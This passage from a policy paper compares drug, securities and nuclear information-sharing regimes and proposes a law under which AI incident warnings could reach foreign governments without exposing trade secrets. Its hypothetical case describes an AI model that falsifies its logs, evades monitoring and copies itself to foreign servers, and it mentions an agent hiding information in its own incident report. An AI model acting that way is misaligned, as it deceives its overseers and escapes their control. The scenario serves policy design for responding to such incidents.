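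### The stricter rule for trade secrets

The FDA's regulation allows the agency to share trade secrets about "manufacturing methods and processes" with a foreign government only if the company has expressly agreed in writing, with a narrow exception for foreign scientists working on the FDA's premises. This category of trade secrets is narrower than the general definition of a trade secret.

In 2012 Congress added another way for the FDA to share trade secrets with foreign governments, in section 708(c) of the drug statute (*Title 21—Food and Drugs*). The head of the FDA or the health secretary, and no one else, must first certify that the foreign government has "the authority and demonstrated ability to protect trade secret information from disclosure". The foreign government must then sign an agreement to protect the information until the company permits disclosure or the secretary declares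 a relevant public health emergency.

Even then, the FDA may share trade secrets in only two situations. It may share information about a factory inspection with a government that could obtain such information anyway and will use it only for civil regulation, not criminal prosecution. It may share other information for an investigation, or to alert the government that it may need to investigate, if there are reasonable grounds to believe that a drug will probably cause death or serious harm. A warning under this statute can therefore contain a trade secret only if the recipient was certified before the emergency.

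Congress also lets the FDA refuse public-records requests for certain drug information that a foreign government supplied voluntarily on condition of secrecy. A written agreement must set how long the protection lasts, and if it sets no date, the protection ends after 36 months. Neither the agreement nor the statute lets the FDA withhold the information from Congress or defy a court order.

### The arrangement between the FDA and the EU

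The FDA has certified the European Medicines Agency and the European Commission's health department. Their commitment, published by the FDA, deals in detail with the ways confidential information could leak out legally:

- If someone requests the documents under EU access law, the European side will rely in good faith on the available exceptions.
- If a court or parliament demands them, it will promptly tell the FDA, where it can do so without harming the proceedings, and try to prevent publication.
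- If EU law changes in a way that weakens the promise, it will tell the FDA.

The European bodies may pass the FDA's information to a member state's regulator only if that regulator has its own arrangement with the FDA covering the same information. A temporary exception applied to non-public information other than trade secrets. This requirement is a practical form of originator control, because the FDA decides in advance which national regulators may receive its files. Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, reported that the FDA had clarified that it had to sign an arrangement with each EU country before unredacted inspection reports could be sent there.

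The FDA's confidentiality commitments with European authorities took more than two years to put in place. FDA's *Confidentiality Commitments*, a list archived in February 2022, dates the EU-level commitment to 11 August 2017, along with those of the Croatian, Danish and Slovak drug regulators. Others followed one by one, and Germany's regional authorities joined only in October 2019. If the AI Office wanted to share American reports with all 27 member states on similar terms, the paperwork could take just as long.

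FDA's *International Arrangements* says that a commitment must exist before the agency sends non-public information, but that it "never requires FDA (or its counterpart) to share information". The text signed with the EU also disclaims any intention to create legal rights and obligations. The main incentive to honor it is that each side wants to keep receiving the other's files.

In practice the regulators share a good deal. FDA's *International Agreements & Information Sharing* describes standing groups, called clusters, that exchange confidential information on particular subjects. The drug-safety cluster, set up in 2013, brings together regulators from the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. They tell each other about emerging safety concerns and about regulatory actions they have not yet published. An AI cluster of regulators from the same places could discuss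 an incident within days, but they would need the same legal authority to share confidential information that the drug regulators already have.

Recent commitments also address the security of the files. The FDA's 2025 *Statement of Authority and Confidentiality Commitment* to the Swiss drug regulator requires the agency to report a breach within one day. Its July 2026 commitment to Japan's drug regulators also covers security incidents. A confidentiality arrangement for AI would need such a clause even more, since a file on how a model evaded its monitoring would be an obvious target for hackers.

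### How securities regulators do it

Securities regulators had to solve the problem on a larger scale, because a fraudster can trade in one country through a bank account in another. Their association, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), created a multilateral memorandum in 2002. IOSCO (2022) reports that eight regulators signed it in the first year and 129 had signed by October 2022, and it counts more than 5,500 cross-border requests for information.

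Suppose a regulator suspects insider trading through a foreign account. It sends the foreign regulator a request that gives the facts and explains why it wants the records. The foreign regulator can then supply bank and brokerage records and the name of the account's real owner. The requesting regulator may use them for the purpose stated in its request and to enforce securities law, but needs the foreign regulator's consent for other uses. If someone makes a legally enforceable demand for the records, the requesting regulator must tell the foreign regulator before complying. The memorandum that sets these rules isn't legally binding, and a regulator may refuse a request that conflicts with the public interest or its essential national interest.

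IOSCO checks applicants' laws before they sign its memorandum. A regulator has to show that its country's bank-secrecy rules won't prevent it from answering requests, which many could not do at first. Investment Executive's *Six more countries join fight against cross border market misconduct* reported that when the memorandum had 67 signatories, another 43 jurisdictions had been checked but still had to remove obstacles. IOSCO listed these candidates separately. It later added some pressure by resolving to gradually limit non-signatories' influence over its decisions, according to CMS's *IOSCO* (2013).

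The memorandum's most useful lesson for AI is probably that its members changed their domestic secrecy laws before they promised to share information. The governments that called in September 2026 for sharing reports of serious AI incidents did so while their own secrecy laws were still in place.

Fewer regulators have signed IOSCO's enhanced memorandum of 2017, which is more demanding than the original. It also covers auditors' working papers, telephone and internet records, compulsory interviews and help with freezing assets, according to SFC's *IOSCO EMMOU*. Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 existing signatories in May 2025 (Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO's Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* (2025)).

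In the United States, the memorandum rests on section 24(c) of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1990. The section lets the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) share its records with people "both domestic and foreign" who show they need them and give "such assurances of confidentiality as the Commission deems appropriate". The SEC's Rule 24c-1 lists the permitted recipients, including foreign governments and their agencies. Together, the statute and the rule meet the requirement in *Chrysler v. Brown* that the power to disclose come from Congress. Unlike the drug rules, they don't treat trade secrets separately. Another part of section 24 lets the SEC refuse to release records it received from a foreign regulator if disclosure would break that country's law, but it doesn't let the SEC withhold them from Congress.

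### What the four systems have in common

| | Nuclear convention | Health Regulations | FDA commitments | IOSCO memorandum and SEC rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic authority | Left to each state | States must adjust their laws where appropriate | Statute and regulation | IOSCO checks before signature; US statute and rule |
| Promise of protection | Only for details sent "in confidence" | The WHO holds notices back until a listed condition is met | Written commitment; certification for trade secrets | Memorandum, plus assurances the SEC accepts |
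| Limits on use | None, unless sent in confidence | Verification, assessment and assistance | Civil regulation, for trade secrets from inspections | Purpose of the request and securities enforcement |
| Originator control | None stated | Consultation, not consent | Permission from the company or the FDA before publication | Sender's consent for other uses |
| Minimum content | Eight listed items | Listed details "where possible" | None | What the request asks for |

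The alert systems specify what a government must send but include few rules on confidentiality. The regulators protect the information at every step, while leaving each agency free to send nothing. Both choices make sense, because a government that must warn its neighbours within hours has no time to negotiate, and a regulator that sends a company's files abroad is accountable to the company.

Under the regulators' systems, agencies also share information mostly on request, although both systems allow them to volunteer it. Sharing on request suits investigations better than AI incidents, because the Japanese government can't request a report about a model that it doesn't know is on Japanese servers.

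### Would alerts work between rivals?

Under a 2007 agreement on drugs and medical devices, published by the FDA, the United States and China must each warn the other in writing within 24 hours of determining that a shipment to the other's country will probably cause death or serious harm. The warning must give the reasons, but details that help identify the shipment and its supplier can follow as they become available.

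The drug agreement has no clause on confidential commercial information, and each side remains bound by its own laws. China isn't on the FDA's archived list of confidentiality commitments. The two governments could therefore promise each other urgent warnings without the safeguards that a full exchange of files would need. The planned AI channel could work the same way, but the drug agreement is much more specific. It defines what triggers a warning, when the warning is due and what it should contain, and it required both sides to name contact points within 15 days.

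The agreement's weakness is that the duty to warn starts only when the exporting country's regulator has determined that a shipment is dangerous. In January 2008, a month after the signing, American hospitals reported severe reactions to heparin, a blood thinner, before the Chinese regulator had made any such determination. The FDA traced the reactions to a contaminated ingredient from China, but Chinese officials disputed that the contaminant was to blame. An AI alert system with the same trigger would also depend on what the developer's government knew and was willing to conclude.

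Some of the content of an alert would have to change for AI. A rival that learns how a model defeated its monitoring can use the method elsewhere, while a neighbour that learns the height and composition of a radioactive plume can do little with the information except protect its population. The nuclear convention's eight items would suit AI alerts where they concern location, time, behaviour and protective measures. An alert should describe the cause only in as much detail as operators need to contain the model, which is roughly the limit the convention sets if its limiting words apply to the cause.

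Commercial secrets are less of a problem for alerts, because server operators can act on an alert that leaves the secrets out, just as a hospital can discard a batch of heparin without knowing how the manufacturer made it.

### Would the regulators' model work for AI?

The FDA's system would suit an exchange with Japan rather well. Japanese drug regulators have had confidentiality commitments with the FDA since 2004, so the two governments know how to write one. The FDA's system is also more flexible about who can receive a report, because it requires the recipient to perform "counterpart functions", while the AI Act refers to "regulatory authorities". If the American agency holding an incident report mainly tested models or handled cyberattacks, its Japanese counterpart could be a body that does the same work, even if it isn't a regulator.

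Certification would be harder because no government has a record of protecting foreign AI incident reports. On a narrow reading, none could yet show a "demonstrated ability" to do so. American officials would instead have to judge Japan by how it has handled drug files and classified information.

The FDA's 2022 list of confidentiality commitments had none from China or Russia, and India's covered only a limited exchange on food. Such a commitment is useful only if the sender believes that the rest of the recipient's government will respect it. The European Commission and the European Medicines Agency can describe how they would resist a parliamentary inquiry. A Chinese regulator that made a commitment would still find it hard to give convincing assurances about a demand from the security services, and many governments would doubt an American agency's assurances for the same reason.

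Securities regulation shows that a rival can join an information-sharing agreement and still withhold its most sensitive files. China's securities regulator signed the IOSCO memorandum in 2007. For years afterwards, Chinese law and officials prevented American regulators from freely examining the audit papers of Chinese companies listed in New York, partly on the ground that the papers might contain state secrets. China agreed to full inspections only in August 2022, after Congress passed a law under which the companies could be removed from American stock exchanges. The United States had leverage because the companies wanted American investors. Neither country has any obvious comparable leverage over the other's frontier AI developers.

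The FDA's division of company information is helpful but imperfect when the cause of an incident is a commercial secret. When a drug harms patients through a contaminant or a side effect, the regulator can usually describe the cause without revealing how the company makes the drug. In an AI incident, the training method itself may be the cause. Under rules like the FDA's, American officials could tell Japan which safeguard failed and how the model behaved afterwards, because that is commercial information about safety. To share a secret training technique that caused the incident, they would need either the developer's written consent or both a certified recipient and a serious enough danger.

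That restriction would mostly slow down the investigation, not the first warning.

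## How could reporting laws let warnings through and still protect secrets?

A reporting law could require developers to file two documents after an incident. The authority would have to send the first, a short summary, to every affected country. It could share the second, a confidential report, only under certain conditions. Most warnings would then contain no secrets, and officials would have clear legal authority to share the few that did.

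The table compares seven ways of changing the law. They can be combined, and some come from proposals that do not concern foreign governments.

| Option | Obstacle it removes | What it leaves unsolved | Did anyone design it for sharing abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name foreign governments and international bodies as recipients | Closed lists in California and Illinois; the Trade Secrets Act's demand for legal authority | Officials may still stay silent | Yes, for drugs and securities |
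| Two-part report | Delay while officials work out what is secret | The developer may write a vague summary | No; a US bill splits published safety documents this way |
| Developer's consent at filing | Trade-secret claims | The developer may refuse, and cannot consent for others at risk | Partly; drug regulators use consent |
| Originator control and limits on use | Leaks to competitors and other agencies | Hard to enforce against a state | Yes, for drugs and securities |
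| Emergency exception | The EU's demand for a prior confidentiality arrangement | Details leave without a binding promise | Not for AI incident reports |
| Law implementing a treaty | Treaties that courts cannot apply directly | Governments must first agree on a treaty | Yes |
| International body that redacts reports | The need for many separate arrangements | One target for hackers; possible delay | Yes, though not with this redaction role |

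### Naming foreign recipients

The simplest change is to add foreign governments to the list of recipients. In California and Illinois, this would end the argument that the list excludes everyone it doesn't mention. In a federal law, it would provide the legal authority that the Trade Secrets Act requires for disclosure.

The clause should describe recipients by their work, such as overseeing AI or defending networks, so that it covers non-regulators like the UK's AI Security Institute. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses how reporting systems differ depending on whether a regulator or a non-regulatory agency runs them. The paper covers reporting within the United States, but the same choice arises with foreign recipients.

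Two bills in Congress have detailed sharing rules that name only American recipients. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced in June, would let the Commerce Secretary share reports "with other agencies", which it defines as federal ones. The bill also preserves officials' freedom to use reports to "respond to, mitigate, or prevent a risk" to public safety. That passage would be weak authority for sending a trade secret abroad, because it only qualifies the bill's limits on using reports against developers, though an official might argue that it covers warning Japan.

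The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports. Congress could let foreign authorities opt in too, provided they register a contact point and accept confidentiality rules before an incident occurs. LegiScan lists the bill as pending in committee. Unless it is enacted, the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors who reintroduce it could add foreign recipients.

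A federal clause may replace the state ones. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER bill, says the bill's sponsor lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. That is hard to reconcile with Hashim, Irwin and Ford's view that stronger state laws would survive.

If the state laws survive, state legislatures should be more cautious than Congress, because the Constitution limits what states may do abroad. A state could require its office to forward each report to the federal government within hours, and let the office warn a foreign government directly only if the federal government raised no objection.

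The EU could make the equivalent change by replacing "regulatory authorities of third countries" in Article 78(5) with "public authorities of third countries and international organisations". The treaty duty of professional secrecy would still apply.

### A summary written for release

The developer should write the summary for foreign governments when it files its report, because it can usually separate its secrets from the rest faster than an official can. The summary needs to include facts that the American state forms don't request: which countries and systems the model has reached, how to recognise it, and what operators should do.

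The FRONTIER bill already uses a similar split for the safety documents that developers publish. A developer could redact trade secrets from the public version, but would have to justify each redaction and give the regulator the full text. If the same rule covered incident reports, officials would see immediately why a company considered something secret.

The format of the summary also affects how much it reveals. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, which draws on 23 experts, separates the evidence a company should log from the smaller part it should disclose. It recommends that standardised reports avoid narrative text and use categories broad enough that many incidents fall into each one. The paper is mainly about attacks on AI agents, so applying its advice to warnings for foreign governments extends it beyond its main subject.

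A warning could describe a model's behaviour in broad categories, such as "falsifies activity logs", but it would have to give the exact address of the affected machine, because an operator needs that to locate the model.

The paper also raises the possibility that an AI agent helping to write a report could hide information in it. A longer report gives the agent more room to do this. In the hypothetical case, the model has already falsified its records, so a person should write the summary from evidence the model could not alter.

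The summary should go out before the company understands everything. *AI Security Priorities*, the July 2026 research agenda, recommends putting "speed and usefulness over completeness". Among ways to improve AI security, the experts it consulted ranked information and incident sharing sixth for cost-effectiveness and second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. Only 14 people scored the options at a workshop, and seven others judged how hard each would be. They were ranking sharing among AI labs, industry and government, so the result only indirectly supports sharing with foreign states.

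A developer could still write a summary too vague to help anyone, so the authority should be able to correct it and demand missing facts. *Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the FRONTIER bill for giving the regulator no power to demand documents, and argues that rules on the contents of reports should be compulsory. Without that power and those rules, both parts of a two-part form might be uninformative.

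### What should trigger a warning?

A sharing clause is of little use if the law requires a report only after someone has died. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) developed eight criteria for sorting incidents into those that need international coordination, those that warrant an alert or other support, and those that need no international response. Under these criteria, stolen model weights, loss of control and help with weapons of mass destruction would trigger coordination at once, even without confirmed harm.

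They justify early escalation when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the damage. The last condition fits the hypothetical case because the Californian company can see its falsified records but not what is happening on a server in Osaka.

Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents. Five warranted coordination, two warranted an alert, and three warranted neither. One of those three was an alleged plot to make ricin, a poison, which the researchers list as a near miss. The criteria would therefore leave out some events that another government might want to know about, so a legislature should treat them as a starting point.

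GovAI's September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations for improving the US state and EU reporting rules:

1. Require reports of near misses.
2. Cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer.
5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
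6. Encourage early and candid reports by testing safe harbours, which protect companies from some legal consequences of reporting.
7. Require developers to plan and carry out fixes, and spread the lessons across the industry.

Although none of the seven is about foreign governments, the first two would give an authority more incidents to warn them about, probably including breaches like the one at Australia's Medicare portal.

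Tracing agents to their developers would help victims abroad. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent had attacked it, but OpenAI didn't identify the agent as its own until five days later (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A hospital in Japan in the same position wouldn't know which company, or even which country, to ask for help.

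Not every near miss should produce a warning, because a foreign ministry that received hundreds would soon stop reading them. The June House bill usefully limits near misses to events that were reasonably likely to happen, would have been serious, and were prevented only by luck or a third party. An authority could collect these reports at home and warn another country only when the same failure could happen there.

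### Consent, control and emergencies

A developer's consent removes the trade-secret objection, and the best time to ask for it is before an incident. The FRONTIER bill would require large developers to file a registration statement every year. The government could also use a form like that to ask which parts of a future incident report the developer would let it share, and with whom.

However, if a developer must agree to release the summary as a condition of filing, it hasn't really consented. The statute is authorising the release and should do so explicitly. Voluntary consent is more useful for the confidential report, where the company could allow sharing with Japan but not with China.

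The company might also worry that the recipient will pass its report to a competitor. Limits on use would address this, along with originator control, which requires the recipient to get the sender's consent before sharing the report further. But strict originator control could make a warning arrive too late to help. If Japan's cybersecurity agency had to ask Washington before telling each operator how to find the model, asking could delay the warning by a day. The sender should therefore state in advance which details the agency may give to operators.

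A legislature can require that a report's protections still apply when the report is shared within the country. The June bill does this by binding every federal agency that receives a report. Congress can't bind a Japanese ministry in the same way, so sharing abroad needs a written agreement, which takes time.

An emergency exception would let an authority share a warning with a foreign government when they have no confidentiality agreement. The exception should cover only imminent danger and only the detail needed to stop it, or officials would use it to avoid tedious negotiations. The authority should also have to inform the developer afterwards, so that a court can review what it did. In the EU, officials would still have to hear the developer first where possible, perhaps by telephone.

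### A treaty law or an international body?

Of these changes, only legislation to implement a treaty would give other countries a right to be warned. It would also settle whether the treaty overrides domestic secrecy rules. But Congress could permit sharing without a treaty by passing an ordinary statute that authorises officials to share specified information through the planned US–China channel.

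An international body would reduce the number of arrangements needed to share confidential reports. Twenty countries exchanging reports in pairs would need 190 arrangements, compared with 20 if each dealt with a central body. The body could remove a developer's secrets and send the rest to the countries at risk. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require its information-gathering division to protect commercial and state secrets and keep secure, confidential reporting channels. They designed that division to check compliance with limits on AI development, so editing incident warnings would extend its role.

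The body would also hold every member's most sensitive reports in one place. *AI Security Priorities* warns that even a domestic sharing system would be a high-value target. The body should therefore receive summaries first and ask for confidential details only when it needs them. Governments should still send the first warning directly to each other, because going through the body would add a step when hours matter.

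### An illustrative clause

The following clause is an illustration and comes from no existing law or bill. It combines the first five options.

> **Warnings to other states.** (1) A developer that reports an incident shall file a release summary and a confidential report, and update both as it learns more. The summary shall state when the incident began, which countries and systems it has reached or may reach, how the model behaves there and what operators should do. (2) If the incident has reached another state or is likely to, the Authority shall send that state the parts of the summary that concern it within six hours of receiving them. The Authority may correct the summary, but may remove a detail only if that detail would help someone cause serious harm. (3) The Authority may share all or part of the confidential report with a public authority of another state or an international organisation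 that needs it to protect people or systems, or for any purpose to which the developer consents. The recipient must first agree in writing to keep the information confidential, use it only for that purpose and pass it on only with the Authority's permission. (4) If people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the Authority may share, without that written agreement, any detail the recipient needs to prevent the harm. The Authority shall attach the same conditions and inform the developer within 24 hours. (5) This section authorises the Authority to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information. A disclosure under this section does not waive any legal protection or public-records exemption. (6) No one may use a release summary as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to prove that the summary was false.

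Paragraph 2 creates a duty because a permission would leave officials free to stay silent, as they are now. It lets officials remove dangerous details, but not embarrassing ones. Export controls and the rules on classified information and personal data would still apply, so officials would have to check them before sending anything under paragraphs 3 and 4.

### The hypothetical case, hour by hour

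Suppose Congress has enacted the clause, with CISA as the Authority and a 24-hour filing deadline. Japan has signed a confidentiality agreement. China hasn't, but it has named a contact point for the bilateral channel. Suppose also that one of the Chinese servers the model reached belongs to a hospital.

| Hour | What happens | Paragraph | What CISA withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The company confirms that its model has falsified records and reached servers in both countries. It shuts down its own copy and preserves the logs. | None | CISA has nothing yet |
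| 10 | The company files both documents. It consents to sharing its analysis of the failure with Japan, but not with China. | 1 | Nothing sent yet |
| 13 | CISA sends Japan the addresses of the Japanese servers, with advice to disconnect them, preserve the disks and distrust the logs. | 2 | Developer's name; the unpatched software flaw the model used; Chinese addresses |
| 13 | CISA sends China the same warning with the Chinese addresses. | 2 | The same, but with Japanese addresses withheld |
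| 18 | Japan can't find the model on some machines. CISA sends the pattern that reveals it and permits Japan to tell the operators. | 3 | How the company's monitoring works |
| 22 | China replies that the hospital's intensive care unit is failing and its staff can't find the model. CISA sends the pattern, with conditions attached. | 4 | The rest of the confidential report |
| 46 | By now CISA must have told the company that China has the pattern. | 4 | Not applicable |
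| 72 | CISA sends Japan the failure analysis so that Japanese developers can check their own safeguards. | 3, with consent | Training methods and weights |
| 72 | CISA sends China the addresses of two more servers from the company's update. | 2 | The failure analysis |

CISA should report the flaw to the software's provider at once, and tell both countries when a fix is available. Telling either government earlier might protect a few servers but expose many others.

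Under current law, CISA could probably send both messages at hour 13, but nothing would require it to. The message to China at hour 22 would be much riskier for the official who sent it, because the company considers the pattern secret and hasn't consented.

A government could also abuse the emergency exception by exaggerating the danger to obtain a secret, and CISA has no quick way to verify that the hospital is in trouble. Sharing the pattern is still a tolerable risk because it reveals little about the monitoring system. If China had asked for the system's design, CISA should have refused, since the hospital wouldn't need it to find the model.

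### Objections to the clause

The most serious objection is that a rival could exploit what it learns from a warning. Leaving out the model's methods helps, and China could examine its own servers without American permission. But if the model has copied its weights to one of those servers, a warning that identifies the server could give the Chinese government a frontier model. Paragraph 2 would let CISA remove the address if the weights could help someone cause serious harm, but the operator might then never find the model. No legal wording can settle whether to include the address. An uncontrolled copy is probably more dangerous than China obtaining the weights if the copy is attacking other systems, and less dangerous if it is idle.

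Some states' promises of secrecy may also be unenforceable, so under the clause, officials share with China mainly information that can be shared without one. Before using the emergency exception, officials should assume that the detail will leak and ask whether they would still send it.

Companies might respond by reporting less. Safe harbours could help, and IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed them before the current laws existed. It also suggested that developers joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit, refundable if they take part in good faith. The June bill goes further than paragraph 6 and would bar federal, state and local governments from using a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action, except to enforce the reporting duty itself. That might encourage candour, but it would make it harder for governments to act when a report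 shows that a company was negligent. GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible because nobody has yet measured how much protection AI companies need.

However, an American safe harbour wouldn't bind a Japanese prosecutor. If Japan could use a warning to fine the company, the safe harbour would protect it much less. The confidentiality agreement should therefore also forbid the recipient from using the report against the developer. China has signed no agreement in the hypothetical case, so the company's main protection there is that the summary omits its name.

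Developers have an interest in a system that works. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body set up by leading AI companies. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) calls for "timely notification of actionable information" to the right actors. Those actors would seem to include a government whose hospital is under attack.

Finally, sharing may be one-sided. The United States has many of the leading developers and would probably send more warnings than it received. In Schwab and colleagues' survey, India has the most reporting provisions of any jurisdiction outside the EU, and it has only five. But the sender gives up little by sending the first warning, and a foreign operator who removes the model may stop it from returning to American networks. Countries without frontier developers can also report what they find on affected machines,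 which the developer may have no other way to learn.

The United States could reasonably send summaries to everyone but share full confidential reports only with partners willing to protect and exchange similar information. With China, both sides could begin by exchanging test messages, which would at least show whether the other side responds. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need to develop a habit of talking before an emergency.
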